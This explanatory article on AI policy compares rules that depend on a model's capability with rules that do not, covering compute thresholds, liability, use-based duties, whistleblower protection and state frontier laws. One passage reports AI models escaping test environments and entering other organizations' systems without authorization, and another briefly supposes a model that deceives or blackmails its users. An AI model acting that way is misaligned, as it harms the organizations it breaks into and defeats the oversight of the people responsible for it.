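# Capability-agnostic and capability-indexed rules in AI policy

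## What makes a rule depend on capability

A capability-agnostic rule has the same scope and obligations whatever an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do. For instance, the European Union's AI Act of 2024 prohibits certain scraping of facial images, whether the system is a crude face-matching program or the most advanced model. A capability-indexed rule has a scope or obligations that change with a measure of what the system can do, or with a stand-in for such a measure. The same Act puts extra duties on the developer of a general-purpose model (one able to perform many different tasks) if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The number of operations is the rule's index, the quantity that determines the developer's duties, and 10²⁵ is its threshold.

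Both kinds of rule appear in statutes, military directives and the safety frameworks that AI companies write for themselves. Lawmakers can exempt weaker systems by indexing a duty to capability, but they then have to predict at what point systems become dangerous and find something to measure. If they leave capability out, they don't have to make that prediction, but they accept that the duty will also apply to systems that would never have hurt anyone.

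"Capability-agnostic" and "capability-indexed" are descriptive labels, not settled legal terms. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) applies "capability-indexed" to the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Belfield (2024) writes of "compute-indexed" regulation in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

### The parts of a rule

Any rule of this sort has four parts: whom it covers, what triggers it, what it requires and who checks compliance. Two duties to report accidents illustrate these parts. Both come from *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jurisdictions where no developer of the most advanced models is based.

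| Part | EU duty on advanced models | Brazilian duty on the judiciary |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Providers of general-purpose models | Public bodies in the judiciary |
| What triggers it | "High-impact capabilities", presumed above 10²⁵ operations, and then a serious incident | An adverse event involving generative AI |
| What it requires | A report "without undue delay" | A report within 72 hours |
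| Who checks | The European AI Office, with fines behind it | Another organ of the state, with corrective action behind it |

The EU duty is capability-indexed because a model's abilities help to trigger it. The Brazilian duty is capability-agnostic because it doesn't change as a program gets better at generating content, although the program must be able to generate something to count as generative AI. A rule can also depend on capability through what it requires. For example, a law could cover every developer from the start but require stronger protection against theft as a model's test scores rise.

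Coverage clauses can also depend on capability. The EU definition of a general-purpose model includes being "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks", so the first row of the table also contains a weak screen for ability. A coverage clause that sorts systems by how much they can do acts as a trigger, and it makes sense to treat it as one.

Schwab and her co-authors divide prohibitions in a similar way. They counted 24 capability prohibitions, which target what a system can do regardless of use; 90 use prohibitions, which target an application regardless of capability; and 13 outcome prohibitions, which target a harmful result. None defines a capability threshold at which it takes effect. About half of the use prohibitions are binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions. Capability-agnostic bans are the norm in the survey, but it leaves out the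 United States, China and all defence instruments, so it misses many of the places where indexed rules are most likely.

The fourth part, who checks, is easy to neglect. Of those 127 prohibitions, 56 percent do not address who would notice a breach. The gap is worse for an indexed rule, which also needs someone to establish the capability reading that determines whether the duty exists. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written at the request of the state's governor, cites earlier AI policy in New York as a warning that widespread "null compliance" can defeat a policy when companies alone decide whether it covers them.

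### Three sorts of index

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the best-known index. It serves as a proxy for capability because it is easier to measure. Belfield explains that governments use it because developers already estimate compute before training, for their budgets. Indexing scrutiny to capabilities would be more direct, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training or even releasing it, and by then it may already have done harm or thieves may have copied it.

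A second sort of index is a measured capability, such as a model's score on a test of finding software vulnerabilities. The score is available later than a compute figure, and people can dispute the quality of the test, but it is closer to what the lawmaker cares about. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes compute as a very imperfect proxy for risk, fit for a first filter, and capability as a better proxy, fit to trigger safeguards. An estimate of risk itself would be ideal if anyone could make one reliably. Other industries do use such estimates. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, the paper recommends using risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds.

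The third kind is a functional category, which groups machines by what they decide without a person. Rules on weapons, for example, treat a weapon that selects its own targets differently from one that an operator aims. The category depends on how much designers and commanders have handed over to the machine, not on how capable it is. A primitive device that fires at anything warm therefore ranks higher on autonomy than a highly capable system that only advises an officer.

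A threshold alone does not make a rule capability-indexed. Bommasani and colleagues list four things that a threshold might measure: properties of the developer, such as its number of employees; the resources used to build the model, usually measured in compute; the model's performance; and the model's impact, such as its number of users. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, puts heavier duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, regardless of what their software can do.

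Indexed rules also differ in whether the index decides only which models are covered or also how strict their duties are. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) describes compute thresholds as an initial filter, after which the developer must carry out extensive risk assessments. A model just over the threshold and one a hundred times larger face the same list of duties, even if their assessments come out differently. In other rules, the duties increase in steps. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own framework, requires stronger evaluations, deployment safeguards and security at each capability threshold that a model crosses. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) sketches a mixture for general-purpose models, in which a compute threshold decides which models are covered and capability thresholds then sort them into lower and higher systemic risk, with stricter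 demands on the higher group. Wrongly including a harmless model does less harm when the index is only a filter, because a later assessment can still find the model harmless, but a dangerous model that the filter misses never gets that assessment.

### Two older distinctions

Legal theory already had two similar pairs of terms. The first is rules versus standards. In this narrower sense, lawmakers fix the content of a rule beforehand, as with a speed limit, while a standard gets its content when someone applies it, as with a ban on driving at an unreasonable speed. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) compared their costs. Rules usually cost more to create, while standards cost more each time a person interprets one before acting or a court applies one afterwards.

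Whether a rule or a standard is cheaper depends on how often people will apply it. Suppose a rule costs *R* to write and *r* per application, and a standard costs *S* to write and *s* per application, with *R* larger than *S* and *r* smaller than *s*. The rule becomes cheaper once the number of applications exceeds (*R* − *S*) / (*s* − *r*). For example, if the rule costs 100 to write and 1 per application, and the standard costs 20 to write and 5 per application, their total costs are equal at 20 applications.

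That comparison seems to favor a standard for the most advanced AI models. Belfield estimated in 2024 that only a few companies could carry out the largest training runs, and only once or twice a year. But Kaplow also argued that people are more likely to do what the law wants when they can easily find out in advance what it requires, which favors a rule. A company about to spend a large sum on training has good reason to want a numerical threshold.

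Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, thinks that fast-moving technology favours standards over rules, because rules are slow and costly to make and go out of date. He would rely mostly on general law on fraud, contract and injury that predates the technology. His objection applies much more strongly to some fixed numbers than to others. A 72-hour deadline goes out of date slowly, but a compute threshold, as the California report notes, may need very frequent updating as algorithms improve.

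Capability-agnostic rules can be more precise than indexed ones, as the two reporting duties in the table show. Brazil's duty applies regardless of capability and has a fixed deadline. The EU duty applies only to highly capable models and requires reporting "without undue delay", which leaves a regulator or court to decide what delay was undue. The legal test for entering the EU category is also loose without the compute figure, since the Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Article 73 of the same Act, which applies to systems according to their use, sets a graduated schedule of reporting deadlines, so the looser wording is not just a European drafting habit.

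The other older pair is technology-neutral versus technology-specific law. Crootof and Ard, in *Structuring Techlaw*, treat the distinction as a spectrum. In their example, a lawmaker could ban AK-47s in a park, or more broadly guns, weapons, or any activity that might hurt others. They also separate this spectrum from the choice between rules and standards. A town's requirement that leaf blower users take reasonable steps to limit the nuisance is a technology-specific standard, while a ban on noise above 50 decibels at night is a technology-neutral rule.

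Whether a rule depends on capability is separate from whether it is specific to AI or neutral about technology. The EU prohibition on scraping faces is specific to AI but applies regardless of how capable the AI is. Rwanda's regulations for civilian drones set a safety threshold and let companies choose how to meet it. A drone might, for example, have to be able to stop within a certain number of seconds. Permission to fly therefore depends on a measured ability, even though the regulations don't specify the technology used to achieve it.

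*Reverse Engineering Informational Privacy Law* groups the usual arguments for neutrality under flexibility, innovation and harmonisation. These arguments apply in part to capability-agnostic rules, which also need no amendment each time a new model appears. The main doubt about neutrality applies too, because a rule that never mentions capability can still rest on an assumption about it. Bennett Moses, a legal scholar, argues that neutral drafting may treat existing technologies properly and still fail as technology changes. Crootof and Ard give the example of a road safety law that requires trucks to stop regularly so that the driver can sleep. The law seems to cover all types of truck equally, but it assumes that every truck has a driver.

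### Missed and needless cases

Any rule can fail to cover a dangerous system (a missed case) or burden a harmless one (a needless case). Lawyers call rules that make the first error underinclusive and rules that make the second overinclusive. For example, if three of ten models are dangerous and a threshold catches four of the ten, at least one of the four is a needless case, and there may also be missed cases among the other six.

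| | Dangerous models | Harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 2 | 2 (needless cases) |
| Below the threshold | 1 (missed case) | 5 |

Lowering the threshold might bring in the last dangerous model along with two more harmless ones, which leaves no missed cases and four needless ones. Raising it might leave one dangerous and one harmless model above the line, for two missed cases and one needless one. If each missed case does harm *M* to society and each needless one does harm *N*, the total harm is *M* + 2*N* at the original line, 4*N* at the lower line and 2*M* + *N* at the higher line. The lower line is better than the original whenever a missed case is more than twice as bad as a needless one. People can therefore agree on every number in the table and still want different thresholds, because some fear catastrophe more and others fear red tape more. *Intolerable Risk Threshold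 Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the same trade-off for compute, where a line below the level of the most advanced models is the most cautious choice but may create unnecessary burdens.

A capability-agnostic duty on all ten models would cover the three dangerous ones but also burden the seven harmless ones. At 7*N*, it looks worse than the lower threshold, but that comparison assumes the lawmaker knows which models are harmless. Without that knowledge, nobody can be sure that the lower threshold covers all three dangerous models.

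Some capability-indexed rules err because they measure capability poorly. *Beyond Training* (2026) objects that training-compute thresholds ignore inference, the computation a model performs when people use it, and so miss a class of highly capable deployments. A perfect capability test would fix this, but *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) argues that two equally capable models can still warrant different release policies if they differ in what substitutes are already available, how far defenders can make use of them, or how fast they spread. A model that adds nothing to what anyone can already download is less worrying than an equally capable model with no substitute, yet a rule based on capability alone would treat them the same.

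Drawing any line at all is also difficult. Bommasani and colleagues define a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a set value and applies more scrutiny to whatever exceeds it. They observe that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold divides them into two categories. A model trained with 1 percent more computation than the threshold is hardly more dangerous than one trained with 1 percent less, yet one developer owes the full set of duties and the other owes none. Several thresholds with increasing duties would make each jump smaller but create more jumps.

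Describing the line in words does not solve the problem. Kevin Frazier, a fellow at Texas Law, proposes in The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* that new AI rules should target abilities that create new kinds of threats, such as helping untrained people design pathogens, and that existing law should handle "boring AI". He counts AI systems' ability to infer an illness or a pregnancy from data shared for other reasons as a qualitative leap, but concedes that reasonable people might see only a worse version of an old privacy problem. He therefore offers his distinction as a guide for directing attention. A statute that imposed duties based on the distinction would need a clearer one.

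## Rules that apply at every level of capability

Lawmakers who cannot define a clear capability threshold can base a duty on something else, such as a harm, a use, an accident or a company. Each of these choices leaves its own gaps.

### Liability for harm

Liability is the oldest of these rules. It makes whoever causes a loss pay for it. Strict liability requires payment however careful the injurer was, while negligence requires it only if the injurer took less care than the law demands. The prospect of paying gives companies a reason to prevent accidents. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls a precaution cost-justified when it costs less than the expected harm it prevents. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes has reason to take every such precaution, since each one reduces its expected damages by more than it costs.

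Liability gives a company less incentive to take care when the company could cause more harm than it can pay for, as Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). In his model, a company spends *x* on care, and an accident that causes a loss *L* happens with probability *p*(*x*), which falls as *x* rises. Society does best if the company minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*L*. But a company whose assets *y* are smaller than *L* cannot lose more than *y*. Unless it is averse to risk, it minimizes *x* + *p*(*x*)*y* instead, and spends less on care. A company with $30,000 therefore treats a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof".

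Suppose an AI company has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $10 billion accident, and a safety program costing $30 million a year would halve that chance. The program is worth its cost because it prevents $50 million of expected harm a year. Under strict liability, a company with $10 billion in assets would save that $50 million in expected damages, so it pays for the program. A company with $2 billion in assets can lose at most $2 billion, so the program would save it only $10 million a year and it doesn't pay for it. A company breaks even on the program if it has $6 billion in assets.

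Negligence gives the poorer company a stronger incentive to adopt the program. If courts treat the program as the care the law requires, a company that adopts it owes nothing even when an accident happens, so adopting it removes the whole 1 percent chance of having to pay rather than half of it.

| Company's assets | Expected saving under strict liability | Expected saving under negligence |
|---|---|---|
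| $2 billion | $10 million | $20 million |
| $4 billion | $20 million | $40 million |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $100 million |

The company with $4 billion pays for the program only under a negligence rule, and the company with $2 billion never does. Negligence has this advantage only if victims can prove carelessness, and Dickinson warns that the complexity of AI can make that impossible. If victims could prove it only half the time, the $4 billion company's saving would drop back to $20 million and it would skip the program. Dickinson considers strict liability a workable alternative, though he prefers that people carry private insurance for losses that are nobody's fault, as they do for medical bills.

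Limited assets also affect whether a company takes up a dangerous activity. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets may build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses, because most of those losses would fall on other people. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the same problem, without the risk of catastrophe, among start-ups that sell automated legal help. A small firm can serve thousands of users at little cost, and one systematic error could cost those users far more than the firm owns. Many of these firms also limit their liability by contract, so a user may have no claim.

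Compulsory insurance is one remedy. The $2 billion company would not buy full cover voluntarily, because a fair premium would be $100 million a year, and $80 million of that would cover harm the company could never have paid for. If the law requires it to insure and the insurer can verify the safety program, adopting the program cuts the premium to $50 million, so spending $30 million on safety saves $50 million. If the insurer cannot verify the program, the premium stays at $100 million and the company loses even the weak incentive it had without insurance.

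In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) favors a narrow mandate for catastrophic risks, under which a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, would cover a few major AI developers. Trout works for an AI insurance firm and so has an interest in the answer, but he doesn't claim that the market will provide this coverage without intervention. His mandate would also be less general than liability, since somebody has to decide which developers are major. Shavell (2005) analyzed a different remedy, which is to let only those with enough assets engage in the activity. That keeps out companies that couldn't pay for an accident, including some whose work would have done more good than harm.

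### Bans and duties attached to a use

The EU AI Act bases many of its rules on what a system is used for. It prohibits some uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. It classes others as high-risk, including screening job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation and design the system so that people can oversee it. A simple program that ranks job applicants by keywords and an advanced model that interviews them are both high-risk.

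The argument for such rules is that context determines harm. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) compares a Ford F-150 pickup truck with a small Fiat. The truck is heavier and more powerful, but an experienced driver taking it through a city at 10 mph is less dangerous than a teenager driving the Fiat at 90 mph. Both vehicles have to obey the same speed limit. Similarly, a model trained mostly on records from North American hospitals may give unreliable answers in a rural African clinic, however much or little computation went into it, and no capability threshold would catch that mismatch.

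Road law doesn't entirely support the comparison, because many countries require a special license for heavy trucks. The power to do damage matters there as well as the manner of driving. Frazier and Reddie themselves would keep compute as a possible trigger for closer scrutiny of a model's data and intended uses. (They call the EU's compute-based category "high-risk", but the Act uses that term for the category based on use and speaks of "systemic risk" for the most capable models.)

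General-purpose models strengthen the case for use-based rules in one respect. The same model can discriminate when ranking job applicants, produce unsuitable content when writing children's stories, and introduce security holes when writing code. A rule for the model as a whole cannot reflect these different risks. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that this leaves regulators with little to base rules on except technical properties such as compute, and that the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". They recommend regulating uses and impacts, and using technical proxies only sparingly.

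Rules about use can still contain outdated assumptions about the technology. Wang and colleagues cite New Mexico's HB 60, which requires disclosure of where a system's datasets came from and which factors in the data produced an output. A lender could disclose both for a scoring program trained on past loans, but the developer of a chatbot trained on a vast body of text could hardly identify which factors produced a given output.

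Use-based rules can also burden far more people than rules about models do. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) examines HB 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. The bill would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI systems that affected people's access to things like jobs, loans and insurance. Its definition of a decision was so wide that it plausibly included minor choices along the way. An employer who advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, since the site's algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan's example is a small business, which by their own account the bill exempted, but a larger employer would have had the same trouble. The EU Act is more carefully drafted, since it exempts a system on its high-risk list that performs only a narrow procedural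 task, unless the system profiles people.

These rules have two other problems that better drafting would not solve. First, if a model learns during training to deceive people, its users are unlikely to notice and may be the ones it deceives. A duty on the user also does not protect that user from being blackmailed by the model. Second, to know which uses to list, lawmakers have to forecast what people will do with a system, even though they no longer need to forecast what it will be able to do. Each new ability of a general-purpose model makes people's uses harder to forecast.

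### Whistleblowers and incident reports

Procedural duties deal with information. Whistleblower protection forbids an employer to punish an employee for reporting a danger. A duty to report incidents requires a company or public body to tell an authority when something goes wrong, as the EU and Brazilian duties described earlier do. Neither depends on a test score. Both help with the weakness that Schwab and her co-authors found in most AI prohibitions, that nobody in particular would notice a breach.

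An employee can see things that no evaluation of a model would reveal, such as a manager cutting a safety test short. In *Position*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, count whistleblower protection among the measures that do not depend on a model's capability profile. Incident reports can also reveal problems before a product reaches the public. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI disclosed similar incidents that occurred during testing. A reporting duty that began only when a company released a model would not have covered these incidents.

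Lawmakers do not always extend these duties to everyone. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, protects whistleblowers at companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model above a compute threshold. It covers only staff whose work concerns the risk of serious incidents, and it requires an anonymous internal reporting channel only from companies that also have large revenues. An engineer at a smaller developer has to rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which mainly protects people who report lawbreaking, even though many dangerous decisions about AI are legal.

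That restriction is hard to justify by cost. A rule against punishing staff who report dangers costs almost nothing to a company that never punishes them. The case for restricting incident reports is stronger, because an agency that hears about every chatbot error may overlook the serious ones. But lawmakers can restrict reports by the severity of the incident, regardless of how capable the system was.

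Reporting duties fail when nobody recognizes an incident, or when a company files its report and changes nothing. They also don't set a safety standard. Employees who are free to speak still need somebody with the power to act on what they say.

### Duties placed on companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the companies that develop advanced AI instead of the models or their uses. Their sample statute covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. The figure is an illustration, and lawmakers could choose another amount, count only compute spending, or combine several tests.

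The proposal leaves open what the companies would have to do, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say they may disagree with each other about the details. The lightest version would have companies regularly disclose what new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they had found in their models, and how they had looked for them. A stricter one might require a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The strictest would resemble the supervision of nuclear power plants, with operating licenses and continuous inspection.

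They take financial regulation as their model because they think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it stays much the same once it leaves the factory, but they supervise the bank itself because its products can become dangerous overnight if it changes how it operates. Rules about an AI developer's models would not apply if the developer guarded a powerful training method so badly that a foreign government stole it and built its own models. A developer might also own a highly capable model that lacks dangerous biological data and a weaker one that has it, and these could each be fairly safe alone but unsafe together.

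Regulating the company also avoids the question of what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust, combine and extend their existing models. If a law requires a disclosure for each new model, someone has to decide which of these changes are big enough to create one. A company that reports on all its systems every few months can draw the boundaries between them however it likes.

The spending trigger depends on how much a company spends, regardless of what its models can do. Suppose one company spends $1.2 billion and produces mediocre models, while another spends $900 million and produces the best in the world. The first has all the duties and the second has none, and a surprising test result at either company would not change its duties. This is an advantage over triggers based on dangerous capabilities, which give developers a reason not to look for those capabilities.

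Capability still matters indirectly. Spending is a sensible trigger only because the companies that spend the most tend to build the most advanced systems. The sample statute also counts only research aimed at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks and, at least in some respects, match or surpass typical human thinking. A company could spend $2 billion on facial recognition alone without being covered. But the definition depends on the research's aim rather than its results, so a company can tell from its budget and plans whether the law will apply.

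Companies might split themselves up to stay under the limit, though Ball and Ramakrishnan expect courts to see through that. They worry more about dangerous models from outside the largest companies. Goemans and colleagues describe how a new way of using more computation at the time of use let a small, freely downloadable Qwen model match OpenAI's larger o3-mini. If models like that became dangerous, supervising the few companies that spend the most would not be enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer. They suggest investing heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, and argue that the leading companies would still need supervision. Goemans and colleagues add that licensing could protect established companies from competitors, and that internal governance can turn into box-ticking.

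The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a voluntary arrangement along these lines. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI signed it on September 29, 2026. Despite the title, "super intelligence" here means AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, explain. Mascellino sets out the four layers of control that the Accord expects of companies that train and deploy frontier models:

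- internal controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses them as well
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these and sees that the company fixes the problems

Three of the four layers concern how the company is organized. The first does require attention to capability, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats, but the commitments don't become stricter at any measured level of capability. A signatory needs an auditor however capable its latest model is. Unlike Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal, the Accord has no spending test. It binds the companies that chose to sign, so a rival could spend just as much and have no obligations under it.

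The Accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the White House announced in December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the deadline for hiring an auditor by signing a contract, and outsiders would know it had an auditor before they knew anything the auditor had found.

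The Accord also creates no legal requirement. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms similarly. There is reason to doubt that self-policing will be enough. ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, says in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* that each of the three leading developers has weakened or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. It adds that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate to the risks. ARI (2026) reported separately that three states had enacted laws on developers' safety frameworks by August 2026, so its complaint is about what such laws require, not a complete lack of them.

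A self-regulatory organization would have more force than an agreement that companies can decline to sign. In the version Lawfare describes, its rules would legally bind every frontier developer, and members could appeal its decisions to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. However, somebody would again have to define a frontier developer.

### What it costs to cover everyone

A rule that does not mention capability can cover systems that nobody foresaw. Identity fraud, for instance, is already illegal, whether someone commits it with a crude AI system or the first one that is good at it. Legislators did not have to predict when such a system would arrive or how large a model it would take. This is a large advantage when forecasts of capability are poor.

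The disadvantage is that many of these rules act late. Liability applies only after someone has been harmed, incident reports are filed only after an incident, and a ban on a use doesn't protect against a model that does damage while its developer is still training it. The threat of punishment can work earlier, but it works badly on people who don't expect to be caught and on companies that couldn't pay. Late action may be acceptable for a wrongly refused loan, which a court can put right, but it is much less acceptable for an engineered epidemic.

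Lawmakers can act earlier by requiring precautions from every developer, but the cost grows with the number of models. If a thorough safety assessment costs $1 million, assessing 20 models a year from the largest developers would cost $20 million. Assessing another 10,000 that smaller firms had adapted would cost $10 billion, nearly all of it spent on harmless systems. Replacing the assessment with a $1,000 checklist would cut the total to about $10 million, but the 20 most advanced models would also get only the checklist.

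A duty on everyone must therefore place little burden on those who pose no danger. Whistleblower protection and a ban on fraud meet that condition, but a months-long test of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen does not. Lawmakers who want that kind of precaution usually look for a way to exempt most developers. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required safety plans and reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. In its final form, it applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and at least $100 million worth of computation.

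## Thresholds based on training compute

Since SB 1047 failed, three American states have written the 10²⁶ figure into law, and the EU uses a threshold one-tenth as high. To find out whether a model exceeds such a threshold, its developer has to work out how many arithmetic operations the processors performed during training. Most of these are floating-point operations (FLOP), named after the format in which computers store numbers with fractional parts.

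### Counting the operations

Developers don't tally operations one at a time. For the usual kind of language model, a short formula gives a good approximation:

*C* = 6*ND*

Here *C* is training compute, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) and *D* is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. Predicting the next token takes about two, because the processor multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total. Then calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

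Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore about

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is almost four times the EU's threshold and less than half of 10²⁶. The EU's Act presumes that such a model poses systemic risk, while the American state laws don't cover it.

Developers can also calculate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of processors by their speed and running time. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds*, one Nvidia A100 processor at its full speed of 312 trillion operations per second performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. Real training runs are slower because processors spend time waiting for data and for each other. Meta listed 30.84 million processor-hours for the 405B model, on faster H100s. At full speed,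 that would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above the American threshold. But Meta reported that its processors ran at about 40 percent of full speed, which lowers the total to 4.4 × 10²⁵, within about a sixth of the formula's result.

The formula should count only the parameters that a model uses for each token. DeepSeek's V3, also from 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the correct figure is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, below the EU threshold. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10²⁵, well above the threshold.

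### What belongs in the total

A harder problem is deciding which computation to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard. Most estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. They leave out trial runs, abandoned runs and fine-tuning, which is further training that adapts a model to particular tasks.

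The laws count more than pre-training. A recital in the EU Act includes all activities meant to improve a model before its release, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training material written by another model). The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* adds up the compute used for the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material modifications. A developer that uses 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training and 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning therefore exceeds New York's threshold, with a total of 1.05 × 10²⁶, but would fall below it if only pre-training counted.

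Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They point out that the research linking compute to performance measured pre-training, and that many companies may fine-tune the same model, so someone would have to keep recalculating the total. They also found that fine-tuning usually used about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and about 14 percent in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. Yet changes made after pre-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Counting the compute used for these changes therefore does little to make training compute a better index of capability, since the total might rise by 1 percent while the model improves as if it had risen fivefold.

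Those percentages date from 2024, and developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which weakens the argument for ignoring it. Heim and Koessler also say that the exact counting method isn't critical, because the compute used in the largest runs grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 14 percent undercount amounts to about five weeks of growth. The choice of method therefore matters little for the field as a whole, but it still matters to a developer whose model is above the threshold by one method and below it by another.

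Synthetic data can make a bigger difference. Suppose a developer uses a 400-billion-parameter model to write a trillion tokens of training text. Writing takes only the two prediction operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10²³ in total, about 2 percent of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B. But if the developer keeps only one draft in ten, producing the same trillion tokens takes 8 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 80 percent of the EU threshold, before training has begun. Regulators have to decide whether the discarded drafts count. Failed runs raise a similar problem because they use a lot of compute and may teach the developer something, but no part of them ends up in the finished model.

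Training compute can also determine whether a company that modifies a model is regulated as a developer. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification takes more than a third of the original's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations. A company could train away the model's refusals to help with weapons using a tiny fraction of that compute. SB 1047 would have set a fixed threshold instead, treating a covered model as a new one if it was fine-tuned with more than 3 × 10²⁵ operations. New York's definition also appears to leave out a company that makes a small modification, because a "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the threshold.

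### What the laws require above the line

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced the first compute threshold in October 2023. Developers had to notify the federal government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, report how they protected them from theft, and share the results of safety tests. The order set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. It also required reports on computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at that speed would take about 12 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

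CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* traces the high thresholds in later American bills to Biden's order. According to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026), the order's threshold has no strong technical basis, and no model on the market had crossed it when the order appeared. xAI's Grok 3 was the first to cross it, in February 2025. Setting the threshold above every existing model made some sense for an order intended to give the government early warning, but it was still a guess about where danger would begin.

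| Law | Compute threshold | What crossing it requires | Heavier duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties in force since August 2025 | 10²⁵, as a presumption that the developer can contest | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model and report serious incidents | No revenue test |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ | Publish a basic report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Above $500 million in annual revenue: publish and follow a safety framework, and disclose summaries of risk assessments |
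| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 1, 2027 | 10²⁶ | Publish a basic report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Above $500 million: the same as California, plus a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Illinois SB 315, enacted in 2026 | 10²⁶ | Duties close to California's and New York's | Above $500 million: the same kind of framework, plus independent audits |

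The state laws are alike by design. New York's law originally included a training-cost test and covered distilled models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones. The state dropped both in March 2026 in favor of California's wording. As Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes, Illinois followed the same pattern. Its main addition is the audit requirement. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed this shared approach as the basis for a de facto national standard. John Bailey, who compares the three laws in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), thinks mandatory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

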